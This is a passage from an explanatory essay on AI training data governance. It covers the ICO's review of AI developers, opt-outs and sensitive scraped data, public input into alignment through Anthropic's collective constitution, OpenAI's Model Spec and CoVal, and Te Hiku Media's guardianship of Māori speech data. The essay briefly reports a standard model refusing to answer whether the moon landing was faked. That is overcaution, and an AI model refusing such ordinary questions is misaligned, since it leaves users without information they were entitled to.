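Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products to explain why it processes their data at each stage of building a model. Apple said it would add details about why it uses training data, its safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude some data. It would add these to its privacy documents and to its legitimate interests assessment, the written version of the three tests above.

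Both examples concern explanation. People who read Anthropic's new policy will better understand what the company does with scraped pages, and may learn where to send an objection. But few people read the privacy policy of a company whose products they don't use. Even the care.data leaflet was something most adults did not remember getting, and a page on a developer's website will reach far fewer of the people whose data the developer uses.

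The second kind of change could matter more, since it might make objections easier to send and more likely to succeed. Its effect depends on details such as whether a developer must reply by a deadline and whether it checks new datasets against old objections. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises. In 2016 it also accepted promises from HSCIC over the unapplied opt-outs, but those were specific steps, which outsiders could check much more easily than a promise of "stronger mechanisms".

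The ICO also admitted that "current foundation model training practices present technical challenges" for complying with data protection law. The law assumes that an organisation knows whose data it has, collects no more than it needs, and can find a person's data again if they ask to see, correct or delete it. But developers collect as much text as they can, often without knowing whom it describes. Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model is still an open problem.

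The report also sets out the ICO's view on whether a model can contain personal data. If it can, a person's rights may extend to the model and to every company that holds a copy. Otherwise, they apply only to the training dataset. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, said that nobody should assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The developer would have to show that the chance of extracting anyone's data was insignificant. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO has warned of growing evidence that people can extract training data, which may include email signatures and passwords.

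The ICO is "raising these boundaries of the law with Government" because it finds this practice hard to reconcile with the law. This could lead Parliament to relax the law to fit how developers train their models, or to require developers to train them differently. The ICO has not said which it wants.

The case for patience is that strict enforcement might force every large model out of the UK, including ones that millions of people find useful, over a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. The ICO expects privacy technology to improve, and says it will intervene where companies expose people to avoidable harm. The case against is that other organisations cannot carry on while they wait for a solution. NHS England paused Foresight, which had never left a secure environment, because doctors doubted that the project fell within its permitted purpose. The doubts about the ten developers'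 compliance are broader, yet none of the commitments reported so far requires them to withdraw or retrain a model. A company that explains its model only after building it seems to end up in a stronger position than one that asks beforehand, because by then regulators have a popular product to protect.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, as drafted in November 2025, would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, so a developer could no longer refuse by citing compelling grounds. That right would help only people who know that a developer has their data.

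### Health details in scraped text

Data protection law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sexuality. Anyone who copies a large part of the web will collect a great deal of this data. Organisations may not use it unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of them fits the training of AI models well.

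The European Data Protection Board proposed a way around this in draft guidelines on web scraping in 2026. As Jameson explains, the board would accept that small amounts of such data, collected incidentally, may fall outside the ban in some cases if four conditions are met:

- The processing resembles what a search engine does.
- The developer did not mean to collect the sensitive data.
- It was genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether the pages would contain any.
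- The developer takes steps to stop the data from spreading.

A cookery blog whose author once mentions having diabetes could meet the second and third conditions, but a forum for people with epilepsy could not easily meet the third, because anyone can see what its members write about. If regulators applied the guidelines strictly, developers would have to leave such forums out from the start, and their members would not need to object.

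The comparison with search engines is the weakest part of the proposal. The board takes it from a 2019 ruling of the EU's highest court on people who wanted Google to remove links to pages about them. Google can remove a link within days without affecting the rest of its search engine, but a developer can't remove one page from a finished model that way. The developer can filter the model's answers, but people sometimes find ways around filters, and a filter doesn't help once someone has downloaded the model and switched the filter off.

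### Copyright opt-outs

Some opt-outs from AI training belong to whoever owns the copyright in a work, whether or not the work contains personal data. EU law lets developers copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the rights. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* sets out the four options on which the government consulted: leaving the law as it is, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad exception for data mining, or creating an exception with an opt-out and transparency measures. The government does not appear to have changed the law since. A newspaper could use any of these rights to keep its archive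 out of a model or to sell the archive to a developer. A patient it had interviewed about her illness would have no say in either decision, because she does not own the article.

### Why one person's exit changes little

Suppose every developer grants the full request of the woman with epilepsy and deletes her posts before training its next model. This protects her from one danger, which is that someone could extract her posts from the model. Models can memorise unusual passages, such as an account of a seizure that names her street and employer, but not passages that were never in their training data.

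But models also learn about people in general, and can apply what they learn to someone whose data they have never seen. For example, suppose a developer trains on posts by a million women in their early thirties, of whom 40,000, or 4%, are pregnant. In these invented figures, 30% of the pregnant women ask both about heartburn and about which cheeses are safe to eat, while only 0.5% of the others do. If a woman asks a chatbot both questions, the chance that she is pregnant is:

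P(pregnant | both questions) = (0.04 × 0.30) / (0.04 × 0.30 + 0.96 × 0.005) ≈ 0.71

Training on enough posts can lead a language model to a similar guess, though it doesn't store a table like this. If one of the 40,000 pregnant women had objected and the developer had removed her posts, the 30% figure would have changed by less than 0.003 percentage points. If she later asked the chatbot the two questions, it could still infer from other women's posts, with the same 71% confidence, that she was pregnant.

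Even a mass exit may not help. If half of all the women left at random, the remaining 20,000 pregnant women would still give a figure close to 30%, with the margin of error growing only from about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Differential privacy has the same limit, since it hides what is particular to one person but leaves what the model has learned from everyone else.

To protect a person from a chatbot's guess about her, somebody has to control what companies do with that guess. The European Health Data Space forbids companies from using the health data it provides to raise a person's insurance premiums, whether or not that person has opted out. A similar rule for chatbots could stop a developer from passing the guess to advertisers or employers, but no individual can obtain such a rule by filling in an objection form.

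Objecting has more effect when the people who object share an uncommon trait. If most members of an epilepsy forum objected together, a model might learn much less about living with a rare form of the condition. It would then be worse at predicting who has that form and at answering newly diagnosed people who ask for help.

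## Public input into how AI models are aligned

An objection form may keep the posts of the woman with epilepsy out of a chatbot's next training run, but it gives her no say in what the chatbot tells other people about epilepsy. The chatbot's answers depend largely on alignment data, such as raters' choices and written principles. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public how a chatbot should behave, but both companies decided for themselves what to do with the responses.

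### How raters' choices become rewards

Developers train a chatbot to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which predicts raters' choices. A standard formula links the scores to those choices:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters split evenly, the two answers get equal scores. If 73% prefer A, its score is one point higher.

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot whether she can drink at her sister's wedding. Answer A tells her to ask her neurologist. Answer B explains how alcohol and a late night can each affect seizures, and what to check about her medication. Suppose also that 70% of people without epilepsy prefer A because it sounds safer, but only 20% of people with epilepsy do, because they have heard it many times and it doesn't help them decide.

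| Who the raters are | Share preferring A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% have epilepsy | 69.5% | +0.82 |
| 50% have epilepsy | 45% | −0.20 |

Training with the raters in the top row pushes the chatbot towards referring people to a doctor, while training with those in the bottom row pushes it towards explaining. About one person in a hundred has epilepsy, so in a representative sample of the public, people who will never need the answer would outvote those most affected by it. A developer that recruits such a sample will therefore get the result in the top row.

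Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaces many of the raters' choices with written principles. Software picks a principle at random from a list, called a constitution, and asks an AI model which of two answers fits it better. A principle about avoiding medical advice would favour answer A, and one about giving disabled people useful information would favour B. Whoever writes the list therefore has a great deal of influence. Repeating an idea also gives it more weight, because the software will pick an idea that appears in six principles about six times as often as one that appears once.

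### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for the public to shape technology, let members of the public write a constitution for an AI model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that they did this because "a small number of AI developers" mostly set the values of AI models, and the public has little opportunity to contribute.

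*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. They invited everyone else to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

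Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Staff supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, but only 275 statements remained after staff removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, staff rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. AI agents can now send emails, so a developer could no longer reject that statement for the same reason.

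To choose among the remaining statements, the organisers looked for agreement across different kinds of people. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the organisers scored each statement as follows:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The invented examples below show how this differs from counting votes. They assume that group 1 contains three-quarters of the participants.

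| Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Everyone agrees | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Yes |
| 98% | 66% | 90% | 0.65 | No |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |

The statements in the top two rows have the same overall support, but the smaller group supports one of them much less, so the formula excludes it. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% in each to reach it. Staff set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They thought training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length.

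Participants mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart. But a rule that selects for consensus leaves out the questions that divide people, and the developer still has to settle those.

Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, plain answers and accessibility for disabled people.

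The public model and Anthropic's version scored within half a point of each other on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, by a gap that implies they would choose it in about 53% of comparisons.

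When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public model's answers resembled those of every American political group slightly less than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. This was consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot.

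Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference in bias could be due to chance. The public's principles applied to only part of the training, because both models learned what counts as a helpful answer from the same human ratings.

Anthropic's staff and their partners chose the population, the opening statements, the moderation rules, the cut-off and the final wording. They disclosed these choices and published the votes and the code so that others could try other choices. But Anthropic does not appear to have promised to use the result in its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, but it had no duty to explain what had happened to the others.

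### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives three goals: empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. The third goal is the kind of private interest that the health juries weighed against public benefit. OpenAI did not ask its participants to review the document itself, so they did not get to consider this goal.

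OpenAI began by paying outside teams to test democratic methods. It reported that some of these teams found that people recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI and were more enthusiastic about how models behaved. Any company that recruits participants online therefore risks getting feedback that is too favorable.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the main exercise, which involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person saw 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices.

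OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to an AI model and had it rank the same answers. On average, participants agreed with the AI model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval of the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people fairly often whatever document OpenAI gave it. Repeating the exercise with no document, or with a deliberately altered one, would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

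Researchers tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules. The researcher was slower but noticed more. For example, in one conversation the researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

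OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants had not considered. The company said it was less likely to accept changes to its higher-ranking rules. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant.

The software vendor OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises three of the decisions:

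| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | This clarifies an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | It could enable political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work |

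By October 2025 OpenAI had said it would allow erotica for adults. Many people objected, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A large share of the participants had supported the change, but this is weak evidence that they influenced it, because OpenAI already intended to move in that direction.

OpenAI responded to participants by publishing what it had adopted and declined, and why. The Irish jurors do not seem to have received as full a response from their government. But OpenAI responded by choice, and participants had no way to challenge its reasons.

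### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the models' growing abilities, because more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. In March OpenAI had said it was investing in public feedback methods such as collective alignment, its name for the 2025 exercise. It does not appear to have credited any part of the October revision to that work.

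Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Members of the public can therefore take part as users but have no role in writing the rules.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz writes that few people would object to any of the five values, but that the values often conflict, and many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they give little guidance on hard cases. Public views would be most useful to OpenAI on those hard cases. A thousand people could help it decide when honesty should give way to care, whereas their endorsement of honesty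 is unlikely to tell it anything new.

OpenAI also cut back its guidance on loving humanity and being curious, as part of what it called retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI does not seem to have asked members of the public, though they might have agreed with it.

### CoVal, an open dataset of disagreements

The most recent company exercise of this kind seems to be CoVal, a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026. It draws on the same participants as the 2025 exercise, but it records why they preferred some answers to others. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria, such as "Give a factual reply only", from −10 (the chatbot should avoid this) to +10 (it should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). After the researchers removed unusable material,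 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria remained.

One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria required an answer without moral or religious commentary, while another required Islamic context to explain why people accept the practice. A developer who had only rankings could have seen that people disagreed, but not that religion was one of the reasons.

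OpenAI released the data in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. The core criteria for the Senegal request include a neutral tone, cited evidence, simple analogies and some mention of gender equality, but omit the full version's call for Islamic context.

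Hitzig and colleagues also use the criteria to score a model's answers. In the full version, an answer that meets a criterion earns:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion written by a participant has only one rating, because the other participants did not see it. If its author rated it 10, it is also worth 10 × 1 = 10 points. One person's strong view can therefore count as much as the moderate views of 16 people. A different formula would rank the answers differently, so choosing a formula partly means deciding how much a minority should count.

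To test the scores, 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, about 75% of the time. CoVal is thus a better guide to the group's overall preferences than to any one member's. A chatbot trained to please the average participant could still disappoint many people, as in the epilepsy example.

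OpenAI states that the criteria represent the participants' views, not its own, and it does not promise to train its models on them. The release mainly helps outsiders. A disability charity, for instance, could look up what participants wanted from answers that concern its members and check whether a new model meets those criteria. But OpenAI chose the requests, so the charity would find only the subjects the company had included.

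Participants may also want to withdraw their contributions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual preference dataset whose page gives a contact address for participants who want their data removed. As with scraped posts, removal would not affect existing models.

### Consultation and the power to contest

Anthropic's participants voted on one another's statements, and OpenAI's ranked answers individually. Neither group questioned witnesses or deliberated together, as a citizens' jury would. OpenAI admits that its participants judged issues in isolation. They could support erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally reliant on a chatbot.

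A proper jury could fix that, and Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies. But *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that better deliberation would leave the main problem in place, because the company would still choose the participants and the questions, and decide whether the recommendations were reasonable. It could keep anything that threatened its business off the agenda. Deliberation aimed at consensus can also conceal who lost out, and a company can then present the result as democratic approval.

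Cohen and Suzor therefore want people to be able to contest a company's decisions whether or not it has consulted them. They argue that the prospect of a challenge gives powerful organisations a reason to stay responsive. For this to work, they say, people need to be able to organise, some power has to lie outside the company's control, and the public needs information from independent sources.

The doctors who got Foresight paused had a joint committee, bargaining power over future data collections, and published minutes that campaigners could search. By contrast, people who took part in OpenAI's exercise and disliked the outcome had no organisation of fellow participants to turn to and no independent body that could overrule the company. Their information about the internal review came from OpenAI.

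Davies gave a similar warning in *Nine considerations for effective global deliberation on AI* in April 2023, before either exercise. Altman had just described a dream of everyone on Earth debating the rules for AI. Davies, who works on giving communities a say over data, welcomed the idea of large-scale deliberation, but thought it could concentrate power in AI companies if it fed mainly into building models and left aside wider questions about controlling those companies. Because the companies have far more money to spend on such exercises than governments or charities do, they could also come to dominate them. Davies therefore wanted outside bodies to monitor the process and raise serious problems.

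The best defence of these limited exercises is that they can reveal concerns a company's staff have missed. Anthropic's staff had drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and several other sources for their constitution, but it had no specific focus on accessibility. Members of the public added this focus, and Anthropic later added a related principle to its products. The participants didn't need formal power because the idea took little effort to adopt and was hard to object to.

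OpenAI's exercise supports this defence less well. Its researchers designed the requests around sections of the Model Spec they already considered subjective, including those on erotica and political manipulation. The rankings usefully measured how people divided on these subjects, but the company already knew the subjects were contentious. The criteria that participants wrote themselves are more likely to contain something the company did not expect.

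Representative samples can also correct a weakness of contestation, which favours people with the time and money to organise. Cohen and Suzor accept that public interest groups struggle to pay for contesting decisions. The people who criticised OpenAI's decision on erotica may have been a minority, and without the earlier exercise nobody would have known how much support the other side had. But critics can raise issues that a company's questions leave out.

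A company can learn from public input and still be free to ignore it. Anthropic gave up very little by adopting the accessibility principle, so that decision is weak evidence of how a company would respond if the public asked for something expensive, such as delaying a profitable product or keeping a whole category of data out of training. Neither exercise tested this, because neither company offered its participants such a choice.

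## Te Hiku Media and Māori control of speech data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of a language that technology companies had mostly ignored. It used them to train its own speech recognition model while keeping control of the data. The recordings put it in a stronger position than the people who advised Anthropic and OpenAI, who had nothing to withhold because the companies already had the data they needed to build a chatbot.

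### Thirty years of recordings

Five iwi, or tribes, collectively own the station, which dates from 1990. New Zealand's governments had suppressed the Māori language for decades. About 71,000 people now speak it fluently. The station recorded interviews with native-speaking elders so that younger listeners could hear the language as people spoke it at home. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku's own account from 2022, describes a meeting in May 2013 at which elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that set the station's digital direction.

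Te Hiku later digitised thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing it by hand was too slow. In 2018 it won government funding to teach computers the language. A speech recognition model learns from recordings paired with the correct text, and the archive had few transcripts. Te Hiku therefore asked people to read prepared phrases aloud, starting with elders and then opening the campaign to everyone. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases. They produced more than 300 hours of speech, an average of about seven minutes each. *Power to the People?* (2022), a scholarly study of participation in AI, also gives the total as 300 hours.

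The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that everyone whose material Te Hiku uses gave full consent. The volunteers clearly knew what they were contributing to. The archive is a harder case, because someone who gave a radio interview in the 1990s probably wasn't thinking of AI, and many of the elders have died. Training a model on their voices resembles the secondary use of a hospital record. Te Hiku can reply that the purpose is the same, since the interviews were always meant to keep the language alive, and that its staff know the speakers' families and answer to their tribes. These are reasonable grounds for using the recordings, but they depend on the community's judgement as well as each speaker's agreement.

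### Accuracy, and who judges it

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that Te Hiku reduced this rate from 27% to 10%, or from 270 errors to about 100 in a 1,000-word interview. Over the same period the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the team moved to a newer type of model. Not all of the added data was Māori speech, since the team also wanted the model to handle English and conversations that mix the two.

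Te Hiku built both its speech model and the test used to evaluate it. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* why it did not rely on FLEURS, a public test covering about a hundred languages. The Māori part of FLEURS consists of sentences translated from Wikipedia and has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers, including four born before 1930 who grew up with little English at home. Te Hiku accepted worse results on FLEURS as the model got better at recognising these older speakers' speech.

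Te Hiku does not share its test, which protects the recordings but prevents outsiders from checking the 10% figure. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the speech of the Far North and includes more men than women.

Control of the model also let Te Hiku decide which errors mattered. Many Far North speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although the spelling stays the same. In 2024 Leoni and colleagues described a new version that had a lower overall error rate but had begun to misspell such words, turning *whakamua* (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua". The overall rate can easily improve despite a fault like this. For illustration, if these words made up 2% of speech and the new model got half of them wrong, that would add one percentage point to the error rate, but an improvement of three points elsewhere would still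 leave the overall rate lower than before.

The language specialists would not release this version of the model. The team suspected that adding 930 hours of English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of the volunteers' recordings, which contain many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic mixed-language speech. A company aiming for the lowest average error might well have released the faulty version.

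### The kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku describes itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings and does not claim to own them. It bases its licences on *kaitiakitanga*, the duty of guardianship. The idea is part of a wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, which holds that Indigenous peoples have rights over their data as groups as well as individuals. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that many Māori regard data as a *taonga*, or treasure, and that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over such treasures.

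The rules differ according to what someone wants to use:

- **The recordings.** Te Hiku does not release its Māori data openly. It considers each request under *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols, and any benefit must flow back to the people the data came from.
- **The speech recognition service.** Outside developers can send audio to Te Hiku's model and get text back without receiving the recordings or the model. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* allows this if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. According to Kukutai, they must first sign a binding agreement not to use the service for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text and speech.
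- **Audio that users upload for transcription.** The person or group that uploaded it remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.
- **Recordings from the pronunciation app.** Te Hiku Media becomes their guardian and may train on them, but only for purposes that fit the licence and help to revive the language.

Without the ban on building collections, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori audio through the service and train a rival model on the transcripts, even if it never saw Te Hiku's data.

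Te Hiku makes the decisions itself. It receives more requests than its small team can answer, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says it gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters. Other researchers have adopted the licence. One team placed its recordings of bilingual speakers under it, according to *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022).

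The weak point is enforcement. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription tool calls building Māori datasets with the tool a "direct violation" but sets no penalty. Te Hiku could presumably cut off a user who broke the rules and sue someone who had signed the agreement, but it would have a much weaker claim against someone who had signed nothing. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights.

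### Why Te Hiku turned companies away

*Power to the People?* reports that the community had to take explicit steps to keep companies from obtaining the data. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that Te Hiku turned down offers.

Te Hiku's reasons are partly about who would profit. It argues in its licences that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open data, because colonisation has held back their ability to develop technology. If Te Hiku published the recordings, a large company could build a product from them within months, while few Māori groups could do the same. Māori speakers might then have to pay for a service trained on recordings of their own grandparents. In the licences, Te Hiku calls this being "colonised digitally". Te Hiku also wants Māori to make the decisions about Māori language tools, and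 a sale would have put that at risk whatever the price.

The same reasoning applies to free platforms. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* notes that Google's terms let the company create new works from what people upload, and that this could include training models. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, advises other communities to start a radio station but not to store their data on YouTube or Facebook. Te Hiku built its own website and app for this reason.

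Because it refused, Te Hiku had to find the money and the engineers itself. By 2022 it had raised $15 million, according to Mahelona. Its model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion in the largest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

### Whisper's 1,381 hours of Māori

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. That was 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had collected for its first model.

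In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) called Whisper's ability to transcribe many languages ground-breaking, but objected to how OpenAI had got the data. Willison (2023) quotes their main questions: where the Indigenous data came from, who gave access to it, and who gave OpenAI the right to build on it and release the result.

Mahelona also asked on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, whether OpenAI had taken the Māori audio from YouTube, and was told that only OpenAI knew (*Source of audio used to train Whisper*). In *Māori language governance & removal*, another user, mmitchell, proposed retraining Whisper without Māori and consulting Māori about how developers could use their data. Someone replied that only OpenAI could do this, because nobody else had the training data.

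The same person suggested a workaround. Whisper predicts the language of a recording before transcribing it, and a developer can set the probability of "Māori" to zero so that it is never selected. But this changes only that developer's copy and removes nothing the model has learned. It would also deprive Māori speakers of the tool without returning any control to them. Mahelona replied that Te Hiku did not want access to the data, only to know what it was and how OpenAI had obtained it.

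Even that modest request failed. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 1,381 hours include Te Hiku's own broadcasts. If they do, the licence did not prevent their use, because a guardian controls only the copies it holds. Retraining Whisper would not fully solve the problem either, since anyone who has already downloaded the current version can keep using it.

*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that general chatbots now handle Māori well after learning from data that companies scraped without permission. Te Hiku's refusals therefore did not keep the language out of commercial AI, although as far as anyone can tell they did keep the companies from getting Te Hiku's own archive. They also gave Māori speakers an alternative whose priorities those speakers set.

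### Who may speak for Māori data

Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but people from all over New Zealand read phrases for its campaign. Volunteers from southern tribes helped build a model whose guardians and standard of good Māori come mainly from the Far North.

*Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (Taiuru, 2021) argues that no single group can represent all Māori, because each iwi is independent, and so are the *hapū* (clans) and *marae* (communities centred on a meeting place) within it. Taiuru therefore rewrote Te Hiku's licence in separate versions for tribes, clans, marae, families and other Māori organisations. These versions also change the access rule so that anyone may copy and share the data if the licence stays attached, but nobody may sell it or use it commercially. Taiuru's approach makes the data easier for another Māori group to use without asking permission, but Te Hiku's protects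 it better.

Taiuru also rejects the idea of a social licence for Māori data. A government agency that claims one implies that it has consulted Māori and won their trust, and Taiuru thinks no agency can honestly say it has. The health cases support part of this argument, since NHS England also assumed public acceptance without earning it.

National bodies also have claims over Māori data. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for New Zealand's tribal leaders, has published safeguards for AI that uses Māori data, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*. A developer seeking permission to train on Māori speech could therefore get different answers from a broadcaster, a tribe, a family or a national trust.

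Taiuru's principles state that collective Māori rights will sometimes prevail over individual ones. For example, a grandson might want to publish or withdraw his grandmother's interview against the wishes of the wider tribe. An opt-out would let him withdraw it if the right to refuse had passed to him, but under guardianship others have a stake in the interview too.

The harm is also disputed. In slides from *AI and data governance*, Taiuru (2025) states that the Māori language "can't be stolen or colonised". This is compatible with part of Te Hiku's complaint, because although nobody can own a grammar, every recording comes from a particular person, who may not have agreed to its use.

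### Te Hiku's work since 2025

Te Hiku has been extending its approach to other languages. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, from November 2025, describes plans for Te Hiku's Papa Reo project to help other Indigenous peoples build their own speech tools. These communities could adopt the method without pooling their data, because each could be the guardian of its own recordings.

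Funding is a more immediate concern. Te Hiku has relied on public funds for much of its technology, and the government also pays for part of its journalism. Te Māngai Pāho's *News current affairs reo first tikanga led and Māori based* lists up to $850,000 for Te Hiku's regional news service. In 2026 the national network of Māori radio stations, chaired by Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, was considering legal action over a possible loss of government funding, according to The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news*. Public funding has not forced Te Hiku to open its data so far, but a guardian that cannot pay its engineers may have to sell access to the data or let its tools fall behind.

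### What patients and website users lack

Several conditions made Te Hiku's control possible, and few other groups have all of them.

| What helped Te Hiku | Patients in England | Users of a large website |
|---|---|---|
| A shared identity and one clear purpose | A shared health service, but divided views on its use of data | Usually neither |
| A trusted body that answers to the community | GP practices, but only for their own patients | A company that answers to its owners |
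| Many recordings given for the purpose | Records created for treatment | Posts written for other readers |
| Technical skill and money | Yes, within the NHS and universities | Rarely, outside the company |
| Control of the main copies | Mostly, within the health service | No, if the posts are public |

Patients are closer to Te Hiku's position than they may seem, because their records are not publicly available on the web and a developer has to ask somebody for them. But patients lack a body with a mandate to refuse on their behalf. The GPs who got Foresight paused came closest to being one, though no patient had elected them.

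A shared purpose may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Te Hiku can judge any request by whether it helps revive the language, an aim most of its community will share. "Better health" is a much vaguer aim. The citizens' juries all wanted public benefit, but some of their members rejected commercial use that others accepted. A guardian of 57 million patients' data would have to make decisions that many of them opposed, and would need rules for doing so, whereas a small broadcaster can often settle such matters by talking them through.

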